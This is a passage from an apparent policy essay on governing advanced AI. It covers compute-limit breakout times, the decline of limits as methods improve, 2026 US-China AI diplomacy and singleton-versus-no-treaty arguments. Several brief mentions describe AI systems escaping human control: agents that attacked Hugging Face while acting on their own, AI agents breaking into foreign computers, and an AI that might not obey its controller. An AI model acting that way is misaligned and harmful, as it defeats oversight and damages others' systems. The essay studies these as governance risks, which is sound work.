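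Breakout could also be very fast. A state that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. A run a hundred times larger would take about a month. Other governments would have to notice, agree on a response and act within that time. They have usually had longer to respond to a nuclear programme. They could gain time by requiring countries to keep fewer chips at each site, or to keep them where a rival could disable them.

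### How long a limit would last

A fixed limit on computing power gets weaker as researchers improve their methods. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls 3-fold a year, the limit has to fall 243-fold (3⁵) in five years to keep out the same systems. If the computing power needed falls 6-fold a year, the limit has to fall 7,776-fold (6⁵).

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Limit after five years | Time to reach it with 16 H100s |
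|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1.8-fold | 5 × 10²² | 3 months |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²¹ | 7 days |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 6 hours |

In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level in language modelling halves about every eight months, a fall of nearly 3-fold a year. Their plausible range was 5 to 14 months, or between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. Scher argued informally in 2025 that the computing power needed to match an existing system's abilities may fall much faster, by 16-fold a year or more. At that rate the limit would have to fall a million-fold in five years. The rate seems unlikely to last that long, but even one year of it would be a serious problem for inspectors.

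Other evidence suggests that a low limit might hold for longer. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the past improvement appeared only in large models, while small ones had gained far less. If so, keeping training runs small would keep researchers from many of the gains. A research ban could also help. If it reduced the yearly fall from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, the limit would have to fall only about 8-fold in five years.

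The number of people able to break the limit matters as much as the limit's size. Suppose 20 organisations can afford a dangerous training run today, and that the number doubles whenever the cost falls 3-fold. After five years, 640 organisations could afford one if the cost falls 3-fold a year, and about 5,700 if it falls 6-fold a year. AI would then resemble the case in which many people could cause a catastrophe, and a treaty between a few governments would depend on each government policing its own population. A limit on training therefore delays the danger, perhaps by five or ten years. In that time, researchers might learn to make AI safe or governments might build better defences.

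### Diplomacy in 2026

Some of the people building advanced AI have asked for restraint. Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. Later that month, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no Chinese signatories.

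China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. China still wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

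A channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other would address a coordination problem, since neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify the other side. One likely reason to notify would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country.

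Bessent had broader hopes for November, saying in a speech on the 10th that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange due by November seems to have taken place at the Shenzhen summit, where Trump and Xi met on the 19th. Xi called for the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that day that officials had yet to settle the details of the incident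 channel.

The most concrete result came from Bessent, who said on 20 November that both presidents had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Leaders give up little by making such a promise, because few want a machine to start a war for them. It also does nothing to slow the development of more capable systems.

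Trump's position on wider rules is unclear. He told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said he and Xi both want regulations. He has also said the two countries could work together on safeguards. These statements are compatible if he would accept a bargain with China but not a global body, though he has not described such a bargain.

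The chip dispute continues. China objected to the restrictions of 16 November and threatened countermeasures, then on 24 November extended its suspension of the mineral curbs. In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's senior policy official, said the United States was not pursuing the "strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Florida that month. Military officials from the two countries had discussed crisis communications in November, so if a serious AI incident occurred, the officials handling it might at least already know each other.

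### One dominant authority, or no treaty at all

Some people think only a single dominant authority could keep superintelligence under control. Bostrom calls a world with one such authority at the top a singleton, whether the authority is a world government, a victorious state or an AI. The argument is that training is getting cheaper. If ordinary computers could eventually produce a dangerous system, somebody would have to monitor all of them, and rival states would never let one another do that. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention two aggressive versions of the idea, in which a state uses superintelligence to seize a strategic monopoly or a developer uses advanced AI to disable everyone else's AI chips.

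Either plan would require someone to win the race that makes AI dangerous. Rivals who saw that someone was about to win would have a reason to attack first, as they would if a state tried to found a world government by force. The winner would also depend on an AI system that might not obey. If building that system carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, the plan would make sense only if leaving AI without a single authority carried a higher risk.

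Other people think no treaty is necessary. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. They would rather improve defences against misuse than restrict who can build AI, because they think restrictions would concentrate power. If they are right about the pace, national laws and ordinary security measures would have time to adapt. But slow adoption by offices and hospitals would offer less protection against a system that acted on its own over the internet, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

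A country might also stop without a treaty if it thought the danger was great enough, as in the row for 50%. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, has called for a ban on artificial superintelligence that "can't wait until 2027". She was responding to a November essay in which Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Wang works for a company trying to build one, which suggests that fear alone has not yet changed what developers do.

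Advanced AI does not meet the first condition for requiring a world sovereign if the United States and China both decide that winning the race is not worth the risk, and each can verify that the other is holding back. If either expects to win safely, AI probably meets the first two conditions, because nobody can safely coerce a nuclear power. It meets the third only if a sovereign could keep track of dangerous computing as training got cheaper, and could control any AI it used to do so.
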